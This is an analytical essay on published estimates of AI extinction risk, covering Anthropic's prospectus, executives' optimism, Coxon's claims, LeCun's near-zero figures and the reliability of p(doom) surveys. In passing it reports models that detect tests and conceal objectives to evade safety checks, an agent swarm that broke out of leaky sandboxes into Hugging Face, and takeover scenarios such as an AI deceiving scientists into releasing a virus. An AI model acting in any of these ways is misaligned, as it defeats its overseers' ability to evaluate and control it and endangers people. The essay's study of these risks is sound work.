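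A company might exaggerate danger in its prospectus to protect itself from lawsuits, or play it down to sell shares. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played it down. He complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine technical matter, and tried to sound like a normal company. His reading is plausible, but he doesn't show what probability Anthropic would have given if it had been franker.

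Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company raised $81.3 billion, and on November 19, its first day of trading, the shares closed 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This doesn't show that the buyers thought extinction very unlikely. thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds will perform identically. The same is true of any other investment, so an investor who puts the chance of extinction at 20% has no financial reason to avoid Anthropic in particular.

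### Why they expect success

The leaders' optimism rests partly on the hope that safety research will keep pace with the technology. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, from November 2025, Amodei called AI development "an experiment" on which Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails". The company had about 60 research teams identifying threats, building safeguards or studying AI's economic effects. One team stress-tests each new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to see, for instance, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Another studies how Claude reaches its decisions. If such work succeeds, developers will find a dangerous ability before releasing a model and can hold the model back until they have a remedy.

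In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", meaning to make them reliably act as people intend. It added that research might help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. On this view, AI will probably go well because its developers will stop if they aren't ready.

Anthropic's prospectus contains several reasons to doubt that safety research will keep pace. Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which the company called a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Claude now does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to detect it. New models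 may also arrive too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place.

Most of these are possible future problems, which lawyers encourage companies to list. But Anthropic described the problem with tests as a limitation it already has. Reuters reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

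Optimists also argue that people can correct AI systems as problems emerge. The Los Angeles Times summarizes their historical argument that predictions of doom from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly failed because people, companies and governments adjusted. Altman similarly says that "society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly". Optimists add that even a very capable AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so people could stop the most dangerous attempts.

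This argument is good when a failure leaves people able to learn from it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then promised to monitor its agents more closely and temporarily paused the training of a powerful model, which is the kind of correction optimists expect. But Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop abilities that nobody discovers until they cause a serious incident after release. People can fix what went wrong after a break-in, but they may never be able to after a permanent loss of control.

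Amodei sounds less sure than his 75% estimate might suggest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political and social systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He apparently thinks success is likelier than failure but not assured.

### If the risk is low because people will respond to it

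One reason for optimism, Pichai argued to Fridman, is that humanity becomes more likely to rally to prevent catastrophe as the risk gets higher. He thinks the "underlying" risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe if people make no special effort, is pretty high, but he is optimistic about the overall risk, which takes their probable response into account.

Suppose that the underlying risk is 30%, that there is a 90% chance of people responding in time, and that a timely response removes the danger completely. (These numbers are invented, since Pichai gave none.) The overall risk is then

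0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%.

An executive who believed all this could truthfully say that catastrophe was very unlikely. But the 3% already assumes precautions, so it isn't an argument against them. If enough people used it as one and the chance of a timely response fell to 20%, the overall risk would rise to 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%. Similarly, a hotel owner who thinks a guest has almost no chance of dying in a fire because the building has sprinklers can't cite that small chance as a reason to remove the sprinklers.

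Pichai didn't draw the bad conclusion, and his prediction that humanity will rally may well be right. But as the head of Google, he is partly predicting what his own company will do. Governments depend on companies like his for early information about what new models can do, so they would be less likely to respond in time if Google did nothing. This is true even if, as he could object, governments will lead the response and one company's restraint would change little.

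His claim that people respond more as the danger grows implies that humanity could be in most danger when the underlying risk is moderate, because the technology could then kill everyone without frightening people enough to unite them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of an effective response always equals the underlying risk. If the underlying risk is 10%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If it is 50%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If it is 90%, the overall risk falls back to 9%, because there is a 90% chance that people respond effectively.

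People also respond to the danger they perceive, which may be quite different from the actual danger. When a well-informed executive says he is optimistic, listeners may reasonably worry less and press less hard for safeguards. Enough such reassurance would weaken the response Pichai is counting on. People can also hardly rally against a danger they haven't noticed, and Ibrahim told Fortune that the pandemic was a reminder that catastrophic risks aren't always the ones people see coming.

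Some evidence supports Pichai's prediction. According to the Los Angeles Times, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including co-founders, signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. After the break-in at Hugging Face, California passed laws on auditing AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

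Leaders can want a response to the risk and still fail to achieve one. Hassabis has pointed out that the world took too long to coordinate on climate change and "can't afford the same delay with AI". That precedent is awkward for Pichai, since the response to climate change lagged for decades while the danger grew in plain view. When a New York Times columnist asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI, he answered "I don't know", because China might not pause if America did. Anthropic has a similar worry about its rivals. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. If everyone waits for the others, they may all agree that the danger is serious and still do very little.

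They may also have little time to agree. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take control of the whole internet in as little as six months to a year, Boston 25 News reports. If he is right, a response that takes a few years could come too late to prevent that.

### The claim that leaders are more afraid in private

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI leaders understate their worry in public. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces his posts, in which he named no executive, quoted no private conversation and gave no probability.

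Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That makes a financial motive unlikely, but it doesn't show how many executives he had heard or how senior they were.

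He was more specific in later interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED he was quoting colleagues at Anthropic literally when he said the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger also called their risk low. Both fear future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. So an executive who tells the press that today's products are safe, and tells friends that the next few years are frightening, isn't necessarily contradicting himself.

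Other people at Anthropic have supported Coxon in general terms. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Neither remark confirms that executives tell journalists something different from what they tell their friends. The Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who instead think that the biggest companies emphasize the dangers to attract regulation that would hold back new competitors.

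Even if Coxon is right, the executives' private probabilities may be no higher than their public ones. Fear depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance might discuss it calmly in public and with dread in private without changing the estimate. To show that leaders understate the risk, someone would have to compare a private figure with a public one for the same outcome and period.

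The posts contained no percentage, but L'Express's *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* later described Coxon as convinced that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. That appears to be Hubinger's estimate, which was more than 10%.

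## People who put the risk at or near zero

Some prominent technologists go further than the company leaders and say that AI poses practically no danger to humanity's survival. The best known is Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both think AI could destroy humanity. Another is Richard Sutton, who later won the same award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. The others are the software engineer Grady Booch, the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

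Published lists put all of them except Zuckerberg at 0% or just above it. It is often unclear whether the speaker chose the number.

### Who chose the numbers

The figure usually attached to LeCun is "under 0.01%". TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave it in 2024, adding that this was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, but did not quote him. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a list of well-known people's estimates, cites TechRadar for the figure, and TechRadar refers readers to another list. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, from a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, also has the asteroid comparison. Neither PrivacyTools nor PauseAI quotes him stating a percentage either. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* gives "~0%" instead, apparently summarizing an interview.

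LeCun's own remarks are emphatic but contain no probability. In 2023 he called the idea that AI poses a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), and in 2024 he called it "complete B.S." (TechSpot). Scribner reported in September 2026 that LeCun considers any p(doom) a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

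A month later, Fortune published *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The article's text applies "zero concerns" to recent incidents with AI agents, though LeCun also said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. Neither remark is a probability, and people can be unworried about a risk that isn't zero. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in any given year is roughly one in ten thousand, and plenty of drivers would say they aren't worried at all.

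Booch's 0% began as a comparison between the risk and the chance of "all the oxygen in my room spontaneously moving to a corner thereby suffocating me", according to PrivacyTools. An ordinary room contains more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If the corner is an eighth of the room, the chance of finding 10²⁶ molecules there at once is 1/8 raised to the power of 10²⁶, or a decimal point followed by nearly 10²⁶ zeros. Nobody can be that sure of anything about a future technology, so Booch was presumably calling the idea absurd rather than estimating a risk.

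PrivacyTools cites a New Yorker article for Andreessen's 0% but does not quote him. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", which is consistent with 0%. Zuckerberg has dismissed the concern without giving a figure. In 2017 he said he didn't understand people who drum up doomsday scenarios and called their warnings "pretty irresponsible".

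Numbers on such lists can be badly wrong. PrivacyTools also listed Sam Altman at more than 50%, based on his half-joking remark in 2015 about the end of the world.

### Sutton and succession by AI

PrivacyTools bases Sutton's 0% on a lecture he gave in Singapore on June 6, 2025. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) confirms that the lecture covered whether humans will lose control of AI. He certainly thinks the alarm is unjustified. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that certain organizations and people stoke the fear because they benefit from it, and BetaKit ran the headline *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*.

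But Sutton may not regard losing control as a disaster. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that digital intelligence, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His reasons were that no world government can prevent it, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

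If AI successors permanently took power from humanity, that would count as severe disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys. So Sutton could truthfully give 0% to doom, as he understands the word, while thinking it very likely that humanity will lose power over its future. (He might not see this as humanity losing power if the successors were augmented humans.) His 0% is therefore poor evidence that he thinks catastrophe in the surveys' sense is unlikely.

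### What today's AI cannot do

LeCun's main technical argument is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will never understand the physical world. These models learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text. He told an audience in April 2026 that their skill with language fools people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes the alternative he favors, an architecture called JEPA that builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to anticipate what will happen. He thinks AI needs something like this to understand the physical world.

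In Seoul on October 12, 2026, Yann LeCun said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he also argued that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over humanity.

If LeCun is right about language models, catastrophe is less likely soon, but not necessarily in the long run. In 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, and he is now working on the kind of AI he thinks could do it. His exception for software is also large. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed to be good at software but didn't need to understand the physical world, and AI that is good enough at software might help build its own more capable successors.

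Gradual progress would help, because it gives people time to notice problems. LeCun has called a sudden leap to superintelligence "utterly impossible". A commenter under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* has some sympathy with this but thinks such a leap is very unlikely rather than impossible. Even with gradual progress, people might miss the moment when it becomes irreversible. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects extinction, gives the example of robots that can build power plants and factories for making more robots. He told CNN, in a story that Scripps News republished, that once such robots exist, humanity may "silently cross the point of no return".

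### Control by design

LeCun also thinks people will build AI to be controllable. In 2023 he said AI would run in a data center with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

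The comparison with jets is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI must be dangerous because nobody can yet explain how to make it safe. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and engineers avoided it in later designs. They couldn't learn from human extinction in this way, because nobody would survive it.

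LeCun believes he knows in outline how to make a human-level AI subservient. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate in which he took part, argues that his approach would instead lead to AIs that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". Neither side can settle this by experiment yet, because nobody has built such a machine.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem for LeCun than for his critic, because he is defending a far more confident claim. A promising design might justify putting the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 1%. To put it below one in ten thousand, he has to be almost certain that the design will work and that everyone who builds sufficiently powerful AI will use it or something equally safe.

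### Whether a machine would want power

LeCun calls the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reports his view that humans seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that a machine can be intelligent without it. Andreessen goes further, arguing in his essay that AI has no goals at all because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

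Soares replies that an AI might transform the world into one where people couldn't survive, even if it didn't want power for its own sake. It would only need to have a goal that more computers would help it achieve and not care about people. A construction company can likewise destroy a frog pond without having anything against frogs. Fortune reports a similar warning from Bengio, who likens building machines "way smarter than us" that have "their own preservation goals" to creating a competitor to humanity.

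LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce hostility. Soares needs several further assumptions, including that the AI has an open-ended goal and that nobody has managed to make it care about people. LeCun can reject these assumptions, but he then has to rely on developers to give AI the right goals and guardrails, which is the same disputed argument about design.

Andreessen's version has a simpler gap, which is that people have motives even if machines don't. A person could use AI to make a weapon, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe without wanting anything. LeCun says the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, AI can attack a company without any motive of its own.

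### Physical obstacles

Even a hostile superintelligence would have to kill people by physical means. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN in September 2026 that this would be hard, according to Scripps News. He gave no probability, so he may not put the risk as low as LeCun does.

Xing compared making an AI-designed virus, one feared scenario, to building a Lego model without instructions. The maker has to get the sequence, temperature and environment right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available online, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply of materials. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety worker who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute,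 made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which aren't connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's, had to get in on a USB drive.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, replied that an AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Stuxnet supports both his point and Khlaaf's, since someone carried the drive inside. But deceiving a scientist wouldn't remove the technical difficulties that Xing described, and even a virus that killed many people would be far from killing everybody.

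Soares answers that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. Xing calls this "handwaving" and wants a chain of physical evidence before governments act on it. His complaint is reasonable, because a critic can't examine an unspecified method, but such a method could still exist. Physical obstacles are a good reason to think extinction much less likely than Soares does, but they are less relevant to severe disempowerment, which doesn't require killing everyone.

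### Asteroids and nuclear war

LeCun's two reported comparisons allow very different probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. Anyone who accepts that estimate and thinks AI is less dangerous than asteroids must put the risk from AI below 0.0001%. TechRadar treats "under 0.01%" as equivalent, but that figure allows a risk a hundred times as high.

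"Nuclear Holocaust" could mean a war that kills a large part of humanity or one that kills everybody. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about both.

| Hazard that AI is supposedly less likely than | Published estimate, and so the ceiling for AI |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet within 100 years | 0.0001% (Ord) |
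| Human extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 0.074% (superforecasters) to 0.55% (experts) |
| Nuclear war that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% (superforecasters) to 8% (experts) |

LeCun said "a lot less likely", which might mean at most a tenth as likely. The superforecasters' estimates would then give a ceiling of about 0.007% if he meant extinction and 0.4% if he meant the less deadly war. The 0.4% ceiling is 4,000 times the one from the asteroid comparison.

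These are only upper limits, and they depend on LeCun's own view of the risks from asteroids and nuclear war, which may differ from the published estimates. The two comparisons are consistent, since someone who thinks AI is less of a threat than asteroids will normally also think it much less of a threat than nuclear war. But the nuclear comparison alone doesn't show that LeCun's credence is below one in ten thousand.

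### What would justify less than one in ten thousand

Astronomers have solid evidence for a very low estimate of the risk from asteroids, because they have studied old craters and tracked nearly all of the largest asteroids that come near Earth. AI more capable than people has no track record, and a short one wouldn't be enough to support such an estimate. By a common statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so it would take about 30,000 safe trials to support a figure below one in ten thousand.

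Scientists can sometimes justify great confidence that a machine is safe before anyone switches it on. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the planet. LeCun has no comparable evidence, because superhuman AI has never occurred in nature.

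He could instead argue that catastrophe requires several unlikely things to happen together. Bengio proposes a formula of this type for the risk if people don't take it seriously far enough in advance:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

In this case, A means that someone builds AI powerful enough to cause catastrophe, B that someone misuses it, C that people lose control of it, and D that humanity's defenses hold. The expression in square brackets is the chance of B or C or both, if B and C are independent. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

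A person who gives each of the three factors only 5% gets 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so even 95% confidence at every step isn't quite enough to get below one in ten thousand. LeCun also expects machines to outsmart people eventually, so he can hardly rely on a low P(A) over a long period. If P(A) is close to 1, the other two factors must multiply to less than one in ten thousand, as they would if both were below 1%.

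A further difficulty is that the reasoning itself may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about the collider in 2010. Suppose a skeptic has an argument that would, if sound, reduce the risk to zero, and is 99% sure that it is sound. If it turned out to be unsound, the skeptic would adopt 5%, the median answer of AI researchers in 2023. The skeptic's overall credence should then be

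0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. To get below one in ten thousand, the skeptic would have to be more than 99.8% sure of the argument.

A skeptic may object that 5% is too high, since people can invent any number of disasters and nobody should give each of them that much chance just because it is hard to disprove. Khlaaf distrusts predictions of AI doom partly because she considers them unfalsifiable. Someone who would instead fall back on 0.1% if the argument failed needs to be only 90% sure of it. So the dispute is partly about how plausible AI catastrophe is before anyone considers LeCun's arguments. A figure of 0.1% would be reasonable for an arbitrary horror story, but it is harder to defend for a danger that Hinton and Bengio, who know the technology as well as LeCun does, take seriously.

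A near-zero probability is easier to justify over a short period. Scribner notes that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The commenter on LeCun's Twitter conversation thinks LeCun's real position may be that the risk is very low for now and that people can reconsider if things look bleak. That would be a sensible view, but it wouldn't support "under 0.01%" with no time limit.

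### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed their minds

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, LeCun called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). After the break-in, he told Forlini in an interview published on October 1 that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul, he also opposed calls to slow AI development.

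He may be right about the cause, but that explanation weakens his argument about control. In 2023 he said experts could be trusted to keep AI safe, but he now says many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He could answer that today's AI is too limited for their carelessness to be catastrophic and that developers will be more careful once AI is more capable, but the incidents give little reason to expect that.

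LeCun attributes the fear partly to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and says its followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". Sutton attributes the fear to people who profit from it, whereas LeCun calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Either could be right about some of the people involved, but their motives for warning of a danger don't show how large it is.

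Sutton's February 2026 talk and the figures PrivacyTools gives for him, Andreessen and Booch all came before the incidents, so they can't show whether the three have since changed their minds.

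## Whether the stated numbers measure real beliefs

Some critics think nobody should take any p(doom) seriously, whether it is the "under 0.01%" attributed to LeCun or Hubinger's "greater than 10%". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She adds that averaging many hunches only produces another baseless number.

She may be right that the figures are poor estimates of the risk, but they could still be good evidence of what the speaker believes, because a hunch is still a belief. Suppose a factory manager tells a colleague that an old boiler has a one in ten chance of bursting this year. An engineer might later work out that the chance was one in ten thousand, or decide that nobody could have known it. Either way, the manager's remark is good evidence that he thought the boiler might burst, and so was aware of a possible danger.

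### Why the figures are poor estimates of the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the fullest case against the figures. They ask how a forecaster could persuade a skeptic that a probability is right.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events, but someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could at least look at countries that had left other international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people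 as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a well-tested theory. For asteroids, scientists can use observations of thousands of small impacts to work out how often much larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

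The project with AI forecasters that Harford describes tries something similar. Its forecasts range from disasters that do a billion pounds of damage or kill a thousand people to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. Physics connects small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody knows of a similar connection between, say, an expensive cyberattack and a permanent loss of human control.

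A forecaster with neither method can still ask to be trusted because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record with ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill with very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, except that it never goes below 1%, so it overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of ten thousand. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point each time.

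If ε is the 1% floor, the average difference between the two forecasters' scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses the squared error. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. For a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster get the better score, an examiner would need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts from each (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule, and about 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

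These totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as rivals in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. The argument still holds, because that is far more questions than anyone could expect a tournament to include.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 superforecasters and experts in its 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so their records don't show which group to trust about extinction through AI, on which the experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The result also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone determined to use such figures should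 prefer the superforecasters' because experts usually forecast worse.

Khlaaf, who considers predictions of doom unfalsifiable, told CNN that scientific claims must be open to disproof "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", Scripps News reports. A flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 meets her standard, because human survival past that date would disprove it. Survival wouldn't disprove an estimate of 10% or 0.01%, because a forecaster who gives either number already expects humanity to survive. Her objection therefore applies equally to people who give a tiny number to reassure the public.

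Even some people who collect or offer these figures consider them unreliable. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the AI Impacts team warns against treating experts' predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth". Geoffrey Hinton has called such numbers gut feelings. According to Harford, he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

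None of this shows that the risk is low. If a thermometer reads 39°C and turns out to be faulty, the child may still have a fever. To show that the risk is lower than people say, a critic has to argue that the figures are too high, not only that they are unreliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the stated probabilities are too high. They point out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that many forecasters belong to circles already worried about extinction. They also think the logarithmic scoring rule encourages high answers, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. That can't explain what developers tell journalists, because interviews aren't scored. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set them aside because they think people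 who want restrictions on AI must justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it doesn't show whether the figures are too high or too low. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions that people who have chosen a career in AI may instead underestimate its dangers.

### Whether people mean the numbers they give

A figure would be poor evidence of belief if the speaker had another reason for giving it. Harford notes that people also make predictions for small talk, to get attention and to build a reputation. He retells the story of an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment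 to the cause.

Social pressure is a good reason to be wary of a very high estimate from someone whose friends would admire it. It is a weaker reason to doubt a developer who calls catastrophe unlikely but, when pressed, admits to a 5% chance, because that figure wouldn't impress the most worried people or reassure anyone else.

People may also answer sincerely but without much thought. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when that AI would exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He doubts that most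 respondents do a careful risk analysis.

Van Erven was mainly worried about how people would use the results, which he thinks draw attention away from more urgent problems. He didn't say his own answers were untrue. But the vagueness he complained about also makes it harder to work out what respondents believe, because two researchers could agree about every specific kind of AI and still give different numbers if they had different kinds in mind. Dietterich's complaint matters less here, since people believe many things they have never analyzed carefully. For example, most passengers think their plane will land safely, though few have looked up the accident rate.

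### The same people, asked for odds

The most serious evidence that the numbers may not express real beliefs comes from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. When it asked them for percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities. These included the 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. It then asked them to fill in the number X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The earlier estimate for AI was 2%, or 1 in 50,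 so it had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

The institute had both asked for odds and changed the examples, and either change may have brought smaller numbers to mind. Asking for odds could have this effect because people mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the numbers are rarely tiny, and see odds of one in a million in connection with lotteries. Researchers could find out which change mattered by giving one group the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and asking another group for odds after showing it only likely events.

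Most of these people probably thought extinction was very unlikely but had no number in mind, and looked to the question for a hint about what sort of number to give. It would be a mistake to conclude that they believed 1 in 30 million all along. Ord puts the risk of extinction from asteroids and comets alone at about one in a million per century. That is some fifteen times their median for extinction from all causes, though their period was about a fifth shorter.

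The institute's tournament report describes this test only for members of the public. Experts and superforecasters may be less affected by the wording, because experts have usually thought about the subject before and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. But even if the change of wording reduced experts' answers by a much smaller factor than the public's, such as 600, a developer's 5% would become less than 0.01%, the figure attributed to LeCun.

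AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents mean something far smaller when they write 5%. It knows of only one observation of this effect. It argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant a minuscule chance. People who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't. One would expect their answers to be lower if the high figures were a mistake that people correct once they think about other rare events.

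The argument about rounding is weaker than it looks. In the public survey, the median estimate for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million, so people can evidently arrive at 5% without rounding up. The argument about reflection is better, although the causation may partly run the other way, since someone who already thinks AI is dangerous has more reason to spend time on the subject.

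AI Impacts has tested other wording changes on AI researchers and found much smaller effects. Its differently worded questions about extinction or severe disempowerment got median answers of 5% and 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the team found a similar twofold difference when it asked how soon machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The researchers evidently don't have precise forecasts. But an error of that size would turn 5% into 2.5% or 10%, and most people would take either seriously. None of these tests had researchers answer in odds, so researchers might still show the much larger effect seen in the public.

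### Who chooses to answer

A survey can misrepresent researchers as a group even when every respondent is sincere, because the worried ones may be more likely to take part. AI Impacts has looked for this bias in several ways.

About 15% of the people who looked at the questions in 2023 left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so dislike of that topic can't explain many of the departures. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also calculated the worst case, in which both the 5% who dropped out and the 5% who skipped the later question about extinction were the least worried people in the survey. In that case, the medians would still have been 5%.

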